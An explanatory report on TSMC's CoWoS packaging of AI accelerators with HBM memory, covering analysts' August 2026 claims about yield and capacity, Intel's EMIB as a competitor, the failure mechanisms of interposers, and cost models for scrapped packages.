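# TSMC's HBM packaging yields and Intel's bid for AI chip packaging orders

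## What did analysts say about TSMC and Intel in August 2026?

In August 2026, several industry analysts argued that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the contract manufacturer of most of the world's AI processors, had left an opening for its American rival Intel in advanced packaging. Advanced packaging joins several finished chips in one package, with much finer connections than a circuit board allows. AI processors need it because they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build by stacking chips and which must sit right beside the processor. TSMC does most of this work with a family of methods called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Intel sells a competing method called EMIB.

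Alan Patterson (2026) reported in the EE Times article *TSMC’s HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* that TSMC's difficulty in joining AI accelerators to HBM gave Intel a chance to win foundry customers, companies that pay another firm to manufacture their chips. Patterson attributed this view to Neil Shah, co-founder of the market research firm Counterpoint Research, and to other analysts who had commented to EE Times. In the central text, a report dated August 17, Shah wrote that HBM's reliance on CoWoS brings "thick packages, yield risk, capacity constraints and high scrap costs", and that this makes room for credible alternatives.

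Shah's own summary in Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) is much more cautious than the EE Times headline. He calls Intel's offer "theoretically attractive" but writes that TSMC still leads in high-volume manufacturing and maturity, and benefits from an industry already committed to the HBM standard. He thinks Intel's chances depend on delivering on time, winning over partners such as Google, MediaTek or a leading memory maker, and solving heat and integration problems. Counterpoint expects more than 130 million AI accelerators with memory in the package to ship over five years, for almost $2 trillion in revenue, or roughly $15,000 each.

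Other analysts had made much the same case earlier. In November 2025 the research firm TrendForce said some cloud companies were considering a switch from CoWoS to EMIB, as reported in I-Connect007's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging*. TrendForce cited capacity shortages, limits on package size and high manufacturing costs, but not yield. *AI Chip Packaging Constraints Create an Opening for Intel's EMIB Technology* (24/7 Wall St., May 2026) based the argument on cost and on an expected shift in demand, with custom chips for running trained models growing from about 20% of demand for HBM processors in 2025 to 36% by 2027. The August version stood out for the weight it put on yield, the point with the least published evidence.

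### How an AI accelerator gets built

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design accelerators and pay TSMC to make them. TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers, and each wafer holds many chips, called dies. Engineers call this stage the front end. The back end, which follows, consists of assembling the dies into a package, sealing it and testing it. A server maker then mounts the package on a circuit board.

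The back end is fairly simple for an ordinary chip, and chip companies have long left it to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor. But an AI accelerator's package contains a lot of wiring of its own. The substrate, at the bottom, is a layered board that connects the package to the circuit board. The interposer, a thinner layer with much finer wiring, sits on the substrate and holds the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side. CoWoS is named for the order of assembly. TSMC attaches the chips to the interposer while the interposer is still part of a wafer, then attaches the joined piece to a substrate.

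In the original form of CoWoS, the interposer is a large piece of silicon. It has metal layers but no transistors, and the research firm SemiAnalysis explains that making one resembles front-end chip manufacturing. Leading chip manufacturers tend to do this kind of packaging themselves because they can make the interposer and already have the processor dies. ASE and Amkor have offered similar packages, but they have to buy the interposer or its equivalent from a foundry such as UMC. Intel doesn't have to do this because it has its own wafer factories.

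The processor and its memory have to be close together because a modern accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, a problem engineers call the memory wall. HBM gets around this by using many data lines in parallel. A stack of HBM4, the generation now entering AI systems, has 2,048 data lines, against 64 on a standard server memory module. At 8 gigabits per second on each line, one stack delivers about 2 terabytes per second. A processor with eight stacks needs more than 16,000 data lines, plus connections for power and control. The wires on a circuit board are far too coarse to fit that many connections in the space available, and longer wires also use more energy per bit and distort the signal. An interposer solves both problems, but only over a few millimetres.

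Packages are also growing because designers want more computing power than one die can hold. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, an area called the reticle size. To get past that limit, designers wire several dies together side by side, and each die needs its own HBM. The industry therefore measures packages in reticles. According to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), TSMC was making 5.5-reticle packages (about 4,700 square millimetres) in volume by August 2026. It plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with around 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks.

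### Two jobs that share the name "HBM packaging"

People use "HBM packaging" for two different jobs, done by different companies.

Memory makers such as SK hynix thin the memory chips, stack them and connect them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical electrical connections through the silicon. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) describes this stacking as a growing constraint on memory supply in its own right, with few suppliers able to do it. The memory maker ships the finished stack as a single component.

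TSMC does the other job, attaching finished stacks beside a processor. The industry often calls this 2.5D packaging because the parts sit side by side on a shared wiring layer instead of on top of one another. SK hynix does not mass-produce 2.5D packages, but TrendForce notes that the company studies them and works with TSMC on them so that its stacks will survive the process.

Shah's criticism concerns TSMC's job. The distinction matters for Intel's prospects, because Intel would attach stacks from the same few memory makers. If memory makers were the ones losing units, through bad TSVs or cracked chips, then sending the package to Intel would fix nothing. Intel gains an advantage only if the trouble arises when the stacks and the processor come together, or if TSMC has no room to do the joining at all. (Patterson's opening sentence has TSMC joining accelerators and memory "on a single chip".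 They remain separate chips in a single package.)

### Yield, capacity and Intel's credibility

The August argument is that CoWoS carries yield risk and high scrap costs, that its capacity is a bottleneck, and that Intel is a credible alternative. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Yield is the share of units that work, but in packaging the term needs a qualifier. Substrate yield is the share of substrates that are good before anyone attaches a chip. Assembly yield is the share of packages that work after the chips are attached. A company can also measure yield on test builds meant to prove a process (validation yield) or on products it makes in volume (production yield), and validation yield may make the process look better than it is.

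The EE Times headline refers to "yield issues", which suggests that TSMC is losing an abnormal number of packages. Shah's phrase, "yield risk", is weaker, because a process can run well and still be risky when many expensive parts depend on each attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that each attachment succeeds 99.8% of the time and that failures are independent. A package with 10 components then has a yield of 0.998<sup>10</sup>, or about 98%. A package with 30 components, as many as TSMC plans for 2028, has a yield of about 94%. The success rate per attachment is the same, but about three times as many packages fail, and each failure can waste more chips.

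Shah gives no measured yield with the phrase in his summary, and neither does Patterson when quoting it. The only figure circulating that month came from TSMC, whose vice president Jun He said six days before Shah's report that yields on 5.5-reticle CoWoS were consistently above 98%. Other accounts soon dropped the qualification. By August 25, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC Packaging Yields Give Intel a Chance* (2026) stated that "TSMC is having yield issues" and advised Western buyers to assume constrained or delayed deliveries for at least 12 to 18 months.

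The capacity claim is better supported, since TSMC itself agrees with it. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors on July 16 that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. In 2023, TSMC had already said that it could meet demand for processor dies but had "very tight capacity" in the back end, especially for CoWoS, according to the investment site I/O Fund. Two days after Shah's report, TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's account that CoWoS was fully booked and that some packaging orders were moving to Intel's plants in Malaysia. There is less agreement about how long the shortage will last. Jun He said in August that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand.

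Low yield and low capacity look alike to a customer because both mean too few finished accelerators. They need different remedies, though, because adding factory space does not stop packages from failing, and a customer who cannot get a production slot would not benefit even from a perfect yield.

Shah names three Intel technologies, but only EMIB is in production. In *The $Trillion Bottleneck*, Shah (2026) places ZAM, a new type of stacked memory, around 2028 to 2030, and XBM, another memory design, in 2030 or later. Neither can relieve a packaging shortage in 2026, so the claim about Intel currently applies only to EMIB. EMIB replaces the full-size interposer with small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate where two chips meet.

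In an independent review of the engineering details that Intel presented at the ECTC 2026 packaging conference, SemiAnalysis judged EMIB-T, the newest version of Intel's EMIB packaging, to be the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages. That judgement covers design and development, and leaves open whether Intel can match TSMC in full-volume production. TrendForce was more doubtful about production. In January 2026, it wrote in its *2026 Outlook* (2026) that Intel trailed TSMC in yield and in offering wafers and packaging as one service. In August, it allowed that EMIB's design could make it cheaper if its yields were comparably stable, which is a large assumption when the criticism of TSMC is itself about yield.

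It is also unclear what business Intel would win. Patterson writes of foundry customers, but a company can buy its wafers from TSMC and use Intel only for packaging. Wei said in July that he would welcome this, because more packaging capacity anywhere lets TSMC sell more wafers. He added that Intel's technology "looks good", but warned that bringing a new technology up to volume takes time. On his account, Intel could gain a real packaging business without taking any wafer orders from TSMC. Customers who moved because TSMC was full could return once it has built more packaging lines, while those who moved over scrap costs would have reason to stay with Intel as long as it scraps less.

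## How does TSMC join AI chips to HBM, and what goes wrong?

The cost of a fault in CoWoS depends largely on when it happens. TSMC attaches the customer's processor dies and HBM stacks to a half-finished interposer, and several risky steps follow.

### From blank wafer to finished package

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how TSMC makes CoWoS-S, the version with a full silicon interposer. TSMC etches narrow holes partway through a blank silicon wafer, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. These are the TSVs that will later carry power and signals down to the substrate. TSMC then builds layers of copper wiring on top and plates tiny copper pillars capped with solder, called microbumps, onto the wiring. The microbumps sit 30 to 60 micrometres apart, according to *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (2023), by the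 TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues.

A machine then sets the processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the microbumps. The wafer passes through an oven, where the solder melts and joins each chip to the interposer. TSMC then washes away the flux, a chemical that helps solder bond. A liquid resin called underfill flows into the gap beneath the chips and hardens around the joints to protect them. A second resin, the moulding compound, encases the chips, and TSMC polishes the top flat.

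TSMC finishes the interposer only after that. It flips the wafer over and grinds down the underside until the copper in the TSVs shows, which leaves the interposer about 100 micrometres thick, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. It adds larger solder bumps (C4 bumps) to the exposed side, saws the wafer into separate modules and solders each module to a substrate. A metal lid or a stiffening ring completes the package, which then goes to final test.

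Faults cost least when TSMC catches them before attaching any chips. Processor dies and HBM stacks arrive already tested, or "known good" in industry terms. TSMC can also check the interposer's upper wiring at that point, but it can't test the full path from top to bottom because the TSVs don't yet reach the other side. A crack from grinding, a via that stays buried or a bad C4 joint will therefore appear only after good chips are attached. By then cured resin holds the chips in place, so one fault usually means scrapping the whole module, including every working HBM stack on it.

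Amkor's *Test Flow for Advanced Packages (2.5D/SLIM/3D)* (2017) recommends testing parts individually and again during assembly to cut scrap. It also warns that testing a half-built package adds risk because it involves handling thinned dies and exposed contacts. Such a test comes too late to save the chips on a bad module, but it can keep TSMC from mounting that module on a good substrate.

### Three versions of CoWoS

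TSMC sells CoWoS with three different wiring layers.

| | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-R | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring layer | One slab of silicon | Organic material with copper wiring | Organic material with small silicon bridges inside |
| Main strength | Very fine wiring everywhere | Less brittle, copes better with warpage | Very fine wiring where chips meet, at larger sizes |
| Main weakness | Brittle and hard to make beyond three or four reticles | Coarser wiring | Many bridges to place, and more materials that expand differently |
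| Example | Nvidia H100, AMD MI300 | A 2026 TSMC cooling test package | Nvidia B200 |

CoWoS-S came first, but its interposer can only be made so large. By 2023 TSMC had reached about 2,500 square millimetres, or three reticles, with room for three processor dies and eight HBM stacks. (TSMC's papers count a reticle as 830 square millimetres, slightly below the usual 858.) Hu and colleagues called interposers of four reticles or more "extremely challenging". *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) puts the practical limit at about 3.5 reticles, the size of the interposer in AMD's MI300.

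One problem with a large slab is that it is more likely to contain a fatal defect. Suppose, for illustration, that fatal defects occur at random at a rate of one per 100 square centimetres of silicon. A slab of 25 square centimetres then has a probability of e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 78%, of having none, compared with 99% for a bridge of one square centimetre. TSMC can also discard defective bridges before building them into anything.

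In CoWoS-L, TSMC stands copper posts on a temporary carrier wafer, places tested bridges among them, fills the gaps with moulding compound and lays copper wiring across the top. The bridges carry signals between neighbouring chips, and the posts carry power and signals straight down. TSMC then attaches the processor dies and HBM much as it does in CoWoS-S, and again adds the wiring on the underside afterwards. Hu and colleagues built a CoWoS-L test package with more than ten bridges in a three-reticle interposer. Its electrical resistance did not change significantly over 1,500 cycles between −40°C and 125°C. This is good evidence that the package is durable, but the paper gives no production yield.

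CoWoS-R uses an organic wiring layer without bridges. Its wiring is too coarse for the most demanding processors, but the approach has advantages. With a comparable organic design, the assembly company SPIL can confirm that the wiring layer is good before attaching any dies, according to Chip Scale Review (2022). TSMC chose CoWoS-R for a recent liquid-cooling experiment with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks, partly because it tolerates warpage better, according to Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*.

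Nvidia's H100 uses CoWoS-S, according to the packaging trade site 3D InCites. A teardown in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found two GPU dies of nearly full reticle size and eight HBM3E stacks on CoWoS-L. The largest accelerators of 2026 most likely use CoWoS-L as well, because the 5.5-reticle packages that TSMC now makes in volume are much larger than it considered practical for a single slab. TSMC did not name the customers or the CoWoS variant in its announcement.

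Shah's August criticism of CoWoS refers to "silicon interposers", which the H100 and the MI300 use. The B200 uses CoWoS-L, which TSMC developed to avoid the yield losses of a full silicon interposer. An argument about the scrap rate of large silicon interposers therefore applies mainly to older or smaller products. CoWoS-L also reduces the contrast with Intel, because both companies now use small silicon bridges, which TSMC puts in the interposer and Intel puts in the substrate.

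### How large the packages will get

TSMC nearly doubled the area of its interposers between 2016 and 2022, while the number of HBM stacks rose from four to eight, according to *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, another 2023 TSMC paper, by Hou, Lee and colleagues. Planned growth over the next few years is much faster. In 2025 TSMC announced a 9.5-reticle version for 2027 with up to 12 stacks, Converge Digest reported. TSMC (2026) then set out the 14-reticle package for 2028 and a larger one for 2029, which will have 24 stacks according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC also expects SoW-X, a separate technology that would spread a system over about 40 reticles, in 2029.

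A 14-reticle interposer would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, the area of a square 11 centimetres on a side. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has enough area for 28 interposers of 2,500 square millimetres, but only five of 12,000. Fewer fit in practice because rectangles leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer. As interposers grow, each defective one therefore wastes a larger share of the wafer.

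### Why the joints and the silicon fail

Most of the mechanical trouble comes from heat, because the materials in the package expand and shrink at different rates. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*, a 2023 study by Yip, Tsai and colleagues from the chip designer MediaTek, gives expansion rates of about 4 parts per million per degree for silicon, 15 for the substrate and 20 for the underfill between them. When a silicon module 50 millimetres wide cools from 250°C to 25°C, the silicon would shrink by about 45 micrometres if left free, and the same width of substrate by about 170. Solder and resin hold the two together, so the package bends instead, which is called warpage.

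MediaTek measured the bowing of a CoWoS package 85 millimetres square. The package bowed by 198 micrometres at room temperature and by 153 micrometres in the opposite direction at 250°C. The bowing at 250°C matters for assembly because solder joints form while the parts are hot. Where the surfaces curve apart, a solder bump may not touch its pad, leaving an open circuit. Where they press together, molten solder can squeeze sideways into the next bump and cause a short.

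Damage can also appear later. MediaTek built a second version in which blank pieces of silicon replaced half of the HBM stacks. It warped 27% more at room temperature, and underfill cracked at the corners of the interposer after 200 heating and cooling cycles. Such cracks can spread into the substrate. The engineers fixed the problem by thinning the interposer from 100 to 50 micrometres and making the C4 bumps taller. The revised package passed 1,000 cycles.

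These problems get worse as the interposer grows, because the mismatch adds up with distance from the centre. Hou and colleagues estimated that a five- or six-reticle interposer would measure 75 to 85 millimetres on its longer side, and they called soldering it to the substrate a "technology bottleneck". Other problems they listed at that size include washing flux out from under the module and keeping the finished package flat enough to mount on a circuit board. They proposed extending the wiring layers across the whole substrate, which cushions the stress and allows much larger, more widely spaced joints. A mechanical sample with a 4.8-reticle interposer stayed within 200 micrometres of flat. Only one or two samples of an earlier, smaller design went through each durability test, so the results support the concept but provide little evidence about yield. TSMC has since passed five reticles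 in volume production, with the high yields that TrendForce reported.

HBM4 makes packaging harder because it doubles the number of connections on each stack. A package with eight stacks has 16,384 data joints under the memory alone. For all of them to work in 99% of packages, no more than about one joint in 1.6 million can fail. With HBM3, which has half as many joints, the limit would be about one in 800,000. With 20 stacks of HBM4, it would be about one in 4 million. These estimates assume that joints fail independently, and they don't account for power connections or any spare lines.

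The industry is also moving the bumps closer together, which leaves less solder in each to make up for an uneven surface. Warpage that older packages tolerated can therefore leave a joint open. Ahmad and colleagues expect shorts, open joints and yield losses to become much more likely at spacings below 25 micrometres. They were writing about Intel's process, but the same limit applies to any soldered microbump, including TSMC's.

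Thin silicon is also brittle. Grinding, etching and polishing can all create defects in a wafer as they thin it (Chip Scale Review, 2025). Patel, Chu and Nishball thought CoWoS-S stopped growing mainly because large, very thin interposers are hard to handle. MediaTek's remedy of thinning the interposer relieves stress on the corners but makes the interposer easier to break. HBM4 affects cracking only indirectly, by encouraging designers to fit more stacks and so build bigger packages.

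### Seams and misplaced bridges

TSMC has to print any silicon interposer larger than one reticle in several exposures. If the patterns from two exposures are slightly out of line, a wire that crosses the seam between them narrows, breaks or comes too close to its neighbour. TSMC's three-reticle interposer needed four masks, the patterned plates through which a lithography machine prints. Hu and colleagues warned that going further would slow production badly and make the seams hard to control.

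More connections also mean more seams, because they require more wiring layers and each layer of a stitched interposer has its own seams. Each layer is also another chance for an ordinary defect. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung estimates HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4, could need twice as many wiring layers in the interposer as HBM3E. Samsung's proposed design has eight layers, about 20% fewer than it estimates the memory would otherwise require.

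CoWoS-L avoids stitching exposures together, but its bridges must be placed accurately. One processor die may sit across several bridges, so each must line up with the die and with the other bridges. If one shifts or tilts, its contacts miss the microbumps above. The connection between the two halves of Nvidia's Blackwell processor carries 10 terabytes per second through such bridges, which leaves little room for error. TSMC's 4.8-reticle sample already contained 18 bridges. HBM4 puts more wires into the bridges that serve memory, so more connections depend on the placement of each bridge.

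The bridges also add another material to a package that already contains several. Silicon dies, silicon bridges, organic wiring and the substrate all expand and contract by different amounts as the temperature changes. TSMC argues in its paper that the moulding compound around the bridges cushions the resulting stress, while Patel, Chu and Nishball describe the same mix of materials as a cause of warpage. Both can be true, since a layer that relieves stress on the solder may still bend as it heats. Which effect is greater depends on the chip and layout.

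### Xilinx and the thin interposer, 2011 to 2013

TSMC's current assembly sequence dates back to its work with Xilinx, which makes chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Xilinx wanted to put four dies side by side on a silicon interposer and planned to send samples to customers in autumn 2011 (Merritt, 2011, *Upcoming Xilinx FPGA shows 3-D IC progress*). The interposer measured about 775 square millimetres, a sixth of the area of those TSMC now makes in volume.

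The two companies ran into serious trouble with thin interposers. *Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026), an interview with the former TSMC packaging executive Shin-Puu Jeng, calls it a "0% yield crisis" that forced them to find a new approach.

In his presentation *Heterogeneous 3-D stacking, can we have the best of both (technology) worlds*, Xilinx's Liam Madden (2013) compared TSMC's newer assembly sequence with an older one. In the older sequence, the manufacturer thinned the interposer, cut it up and mounted it on the substrate before adding the chips. Engineers could test the interposer before risking any good dies, but they had to handle bare, thin silicon. TSMC's sequence attaches the chips and moulds resin around them while the interposer wafer is still thick, so the chips and resin support the silicon during grinding. This makes the wafer sturdier, but some faults come to light only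 after TSMC has attached good chips.

The change of order probably did much to end the crisis, though Madden's slides give no yields for either method. Xilinx's own technical paper, *Enabling Manufacturable 3-D Technology and Ecosystems Using a 28-nm FPGA*, credits a combination of developments, including a new stacking method, better yield on the back of the interposer and control of warpage. TSMC dates volume production of the first two devices to early 2013, somewhat over a year after the planned sampling date. That is the longest the repair could have taken, but only if the crisis began after sampling.

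### Nvidia's Blackwell, 2024

Blackwell, the first high-volume product on CoWoS-L, ran into problems in the summer of 2024. On August 3, Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, cited a report from The Information that design flaws would delay the chips. A day later, Patel, Chu and Nishball blamed both TSMC's packaging and Nvidia's design. They pointed to warpage and the difficulty of placing bridges, and relayed rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges as well as the processor's top metal layers and bumps.

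Nvidia gave a narrower account in its results of August 28, writing that it had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". A mask change alters the chip itself, before packaging begins. Nvidia also set money aside for "low-yielding Blackwell material". In October its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip worked but that a design flaw had lowered its yield, and that the fault was entirely Nvidia's. According to heise's *Blackwell*, which carried the remarks, he also credited TSMC with helping to fix the flaw.

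These statements attribute the fault to Nvidia's design and say a change to the processor die fixed it. They don't establish whether the chip failed electrically or only after bonding. A new mask could correct either problem, because a processor's top metal layers and bumps are the parts that meet the package. In August, an analyst asked Huang directly about packaging problems. Huang replied that the mask change was complete and that the chip had needed no functional changes. His answer neither confirmed nor denied a packaging fault, though The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* treated it as settling the matter. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, a September report based on unnamed sources, still traced the trouble to CoWoS-L.

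Nvidia had finished the repair, a mask change, less than four weeks after the first public reports, but the work must have started earlier, because new masks take months to make and check. Culpium's sources expected the main server version to ship in early December, about a month behind its original schedule.

Blackwell is therefore poor evidence that TSMC assembles packages badly. If the rumours about the bumps and bridges were right, Blackwell shows that designers have to fit a processor to its package. This applies to Intel's packages too, so a customer who moves to Intel would have to redo some of that work.

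## What does a failed package cost?

A package with four processor dies and 12 HBM stacks needs 16 placements. If failures are independent, as before, the assembly yield is p<sup>16</sup>, where p is the success rate of each placement. A p of 99.9% gives a yield of 98.4%, and 99.5% gives 92.3%. At 99%, the yield is 85.1%, so the factory would lose about one package in seven.

The formula is only a rough guide. It underestimates losses because it leaves out the steps after placement, such as grinding the interposer and soldering the module to its substrate. But it overestimates losses from warpage, which tends to spoil several joints in the same package. Failures clustered like this ruin fewer packages than the same number scattered at random.

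### Spreading the loss over the good packages

If the manufacturer scraps every failed package whole, the cost per good package is the total input cost divided by the yield. With $10,000 of inputs per package, each good package costs $10,204 at 98% yield, $11,111 at 90% and $20,000 at 50%. *DT-MATCH* (2026), which proposes matching chips according to their defects before putting them together, uses the same formula. In one of its test designs, better matching raises the average yield from 75.2% to 97.8% and cuts the cost per good unit from $3,324 to $2,556.

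Dividing the total cost by a single yield doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each part. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model for products built from several dies, charges each part only for failures in the steps it goes through. For each part, the extra cost per good package is the part's cost multiplied by (1/Y − 1), where Y is the product of the yields of those steps. The table applies this to the $10,000 package, assuming yields of 98% for making the interposer, 99.9% for each of 16 placements and 99% for mounting the module on the substrate.

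| Part | Steps it has to survive | Extra cost per good package |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer, $1,000 | Its own manufacture, placement, mounting | $47 |
| Processor dies and HBM, $8,500 | Placement, mounting | $224 |
| Substrate, $500 | Mounting | $5 |

Working chips account for about four-fifths of the loss. The model also assumes that the factory finds a bad interposer before putting anything on it. This is only partly true of CoWoS, because TSMC can't fully test the vertical connections until the chips are in place. If all the interposer faults in this example were found only then, the cost of the lost chips would rise from $224 to about $402.

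*NoP Generator* (2026), a design tool for multi-chip packages, applies the same reasoning to each join. The loss from a failed join depends on the value already built into the parts, so the tool searches for the cheapest order of assembly. The cost model in *CarbonPATH* (2026) doesn't suit an AI accelerator. It divides the cost of the dies, interposer and substrate by the bonding yield, then adds the cost of memory without adjusting it for yield. That would be reasonable for memory mounted elsewhere on the circuit board, but with HBM it leaves out the most expensive part of a scrapped package.

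### What is in the package

The best public cost breakdown for a real accelerator is *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates $900 for the two processor dies, $1,100 for packaging, and about $2,900 for the 192 gigabytes of HBM, at around $15 per gigabyte. Chips lost in failed packages add about $1,000, with a range of $420 to $1,700. Power hardware and other extras make up the remainder.

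The $1,000 loss comes from Epoch AI's model, which was run with packaging yields between 65% and 95%. Epoch AI applied the loss only to the dies and HBM, because the extras are added after the package passes its final test and the packaging figure already includes failures. Epoch AI calculated that figure by dividing TSMC's revenue by the number of good packages. The dies and HBM together cost about $3,780, so a $1,000 loss corresponds to a yield of about 79%, and other yields give very different losses.

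| Assembly yield | Cost per good package, $10,000 of inputs | B200 dies and HBM lost per good package |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $10,101 | $38 |
| 98% | $10,204 | $77 |
| 90% | $11,111 | $420 |
| 80% | $12,500 | $945 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $3,780 |

Whether CoWoS has the "high scrap costs" Shah described to Patterson therefore depends almost entirely on its yield. At the 98% yield TrendForce reported for TSMC's newest large packages, waste would be a little over 1% of the production cost of a chip like the B200, compared with about 15% at an 80% yield.

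Memory is making each failure more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 15% for packaging and 13% for processor dies. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* puts the HBM in a rack of 72 processors at $382,000, or about $5,300 each. It puts the B200's memory at about $2,200, well below Epoch AI's figure, so these prices are rough. The brokerage Bernstein expects HBM4 to reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027, according to TrendForce. Rubin's 288 gigabytes would then cost about $15,300, and even a 98% yield would waste about $310 of memory for each good package.

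These sums cover only the parts. A failed package also costs Nvidia a sale when customers are waiting for every accelerator and no packaging slot is free to make a replacement. That sale is worth several times as much as the chips in the package. Epoch AI cites selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200.

### Who pays for the lost memory

Nvidia buys HBM itself and has it packaged beside its processors. The newsletter streetsignal notes that Nvidia's annual report includes "the cost of purchased memory products" in its inventory. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that HBM made up about half of the share for AI processors, which works out at roughly $1.4 billion of memory waiting to be packaged.

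Outsourced assembly companies usually leave the risk with the customer. ASEH, the parent company of ASE, says a typical job starts with consigned wafers, which the customer supplies but still owns. Amkor says in its *Form 10-K* for 2025 that title and risk of loss for such wafers generally stay with the customer. If TSMC works on similar terms, Nvidia loses the memory when a package fails, and TSMC loses at most its own work and materials.

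TSMC doesn't publish its contracts, but there is some sign that it shares the loss when a package fails. Its packaging vice president, Jun He, has said that TSMC must keep yields above 90% to avoid financial losses, according to a Taipei Times report reposted by SemiWiki. He may have meant compensation to customers or only packaging work that TSMC isn't paid for. Nvidia, a TSMC customer, absorbed such a cost in 2024 when it recorded a provision for low-yielding Blackwell material, but it had accepted that the flaw was in its own design.

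The question is more awkward for a company thinking of moving to Intel. It would give Intel processor dies bought from TSMC and HBM bought from a memory maker, and under the usual terms it would bear the loss if Intel's process failed. Intel could offer to cover the loss, but on the B200 figures, each failure would destroy about $3,800 of chips for a packaging job worth about $1,100, cancelling the revenue from more than three good packages.

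### Faults found before the chips go on

A bad substrate costs much less if it is found before the chips are attached. Suppose the $10,000 package includes a $500 substrate and only half of the substrates are good. Each good one then costs $1,000, which adds $500 to the package. A 50% assembly yield would add $10,000, because each failed package also wastes its processor and HBM stacks. The difference matters most for Intel's EMIB, because its bridges are part of the substrate.

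For this reason, Feng and Ma recommend finishing and testing the wiring layer before attaching chips, since a poor package yield otherwise wastes good dies on a large scale. But at a 50% substrate yield, a manufacturer still has to start two substrates for every one it uses, and TrendForce reports that Jun He named substrates in August as one of the main bottlenecks in AI hardware. The method also depends on accurate inspection. If 5% of the substrates that pass turn out to be bad once the chips are attached, the loss is about $550 per good package, more than the cost of throwing away every second substrate.

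This is also why manufacturers want to package only "known good" dies, which have passed testing. Epoch AI uses 60% as its most likely yield for processor dies as large as Blackwell's. If dies weren't tested before packaging, only 36% of packages with two such dies would have two good ones, before counting any other faults. With testing, each bad die costs Nvidia roughly $260, and no other components are lost.

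A "known good" part is one that has passed its tests so far. If one part in 200 is bad despite passing, a package with 16 parts has a 92.3% chance of containing only good ones, the same as the chance of placing all 16 correctly when each placement succeeds 99.5% of the time. Early tests also can't catch damage done during assembly. Amkor offers system-level testing, which runs the product much as its user would, to catch defects that wafer and package tests miss. It expects this testing to matter more as packages hold more components.

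### Yield, package size and output

The number of good packages equals the number of interposer wafers times the interposers per wafer times the yield. Raising the yield from 98% to 99% adds about 1% to output. Raising it from 90% to 98% adds about 9%, and raising it from 50% to 98% nearly doubles it. A factory already at 98% can gain little output from better yield, even if it has more orders than it can fill.

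Package size has a much larger effect. In the next table, the interposers are square and sit in straight rows and columns on a 300-millimetre wafer, with a 3-millimetre margin at the edge and no space between them for saw cuts. One reticle is 858 square millimetres. The last column divides the $17,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a CoWoS-L wafer by the number of interposers on it, before any yield loss.

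| Interposer size | Side of the square | Interposers per wafer | Good packages from 1,000 wafers at 98% yield | Wafer cost per interposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 53 mm | 16 | 15,680 | $1,060 |
| 5.5 reticles | 69 mm | 9 | 8,820 | $1,890 |
| 9.5 reticles | 90 mm | 5 | 4,900 | $3,400 |
| 14 reticles | 110 mm | 2 | 1,960 | $8,500 |

Going from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles cuts the output of each wafer by 44%, so TSMC would need 78% more wafers to ship the same number of packages. At 3.3 reticles, the yield would have to fall from 98% to 55% to reduce output as much.

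The count for 14 reticles depends on the layout. Staggered rows would fit three squares, and oblong interposers of about 140 by 86 millimetres might just allow four. Real production lines may also fit fewer interposers than this geometry suggests. According to TrendForce's *Rapidus Scales Up Advanced Packaging, Targets 8-Reticle Interposers With 600mm Panels* (2026), the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus counts only four eight-reticle interposers on a wafer, while the method used here gives at least five. Rapidus wants to use square panels instead. A panel 600 millimetres on a side has about five times the area of a wafer but holds 49 of the same interposers, because it wastes little area at the edges.

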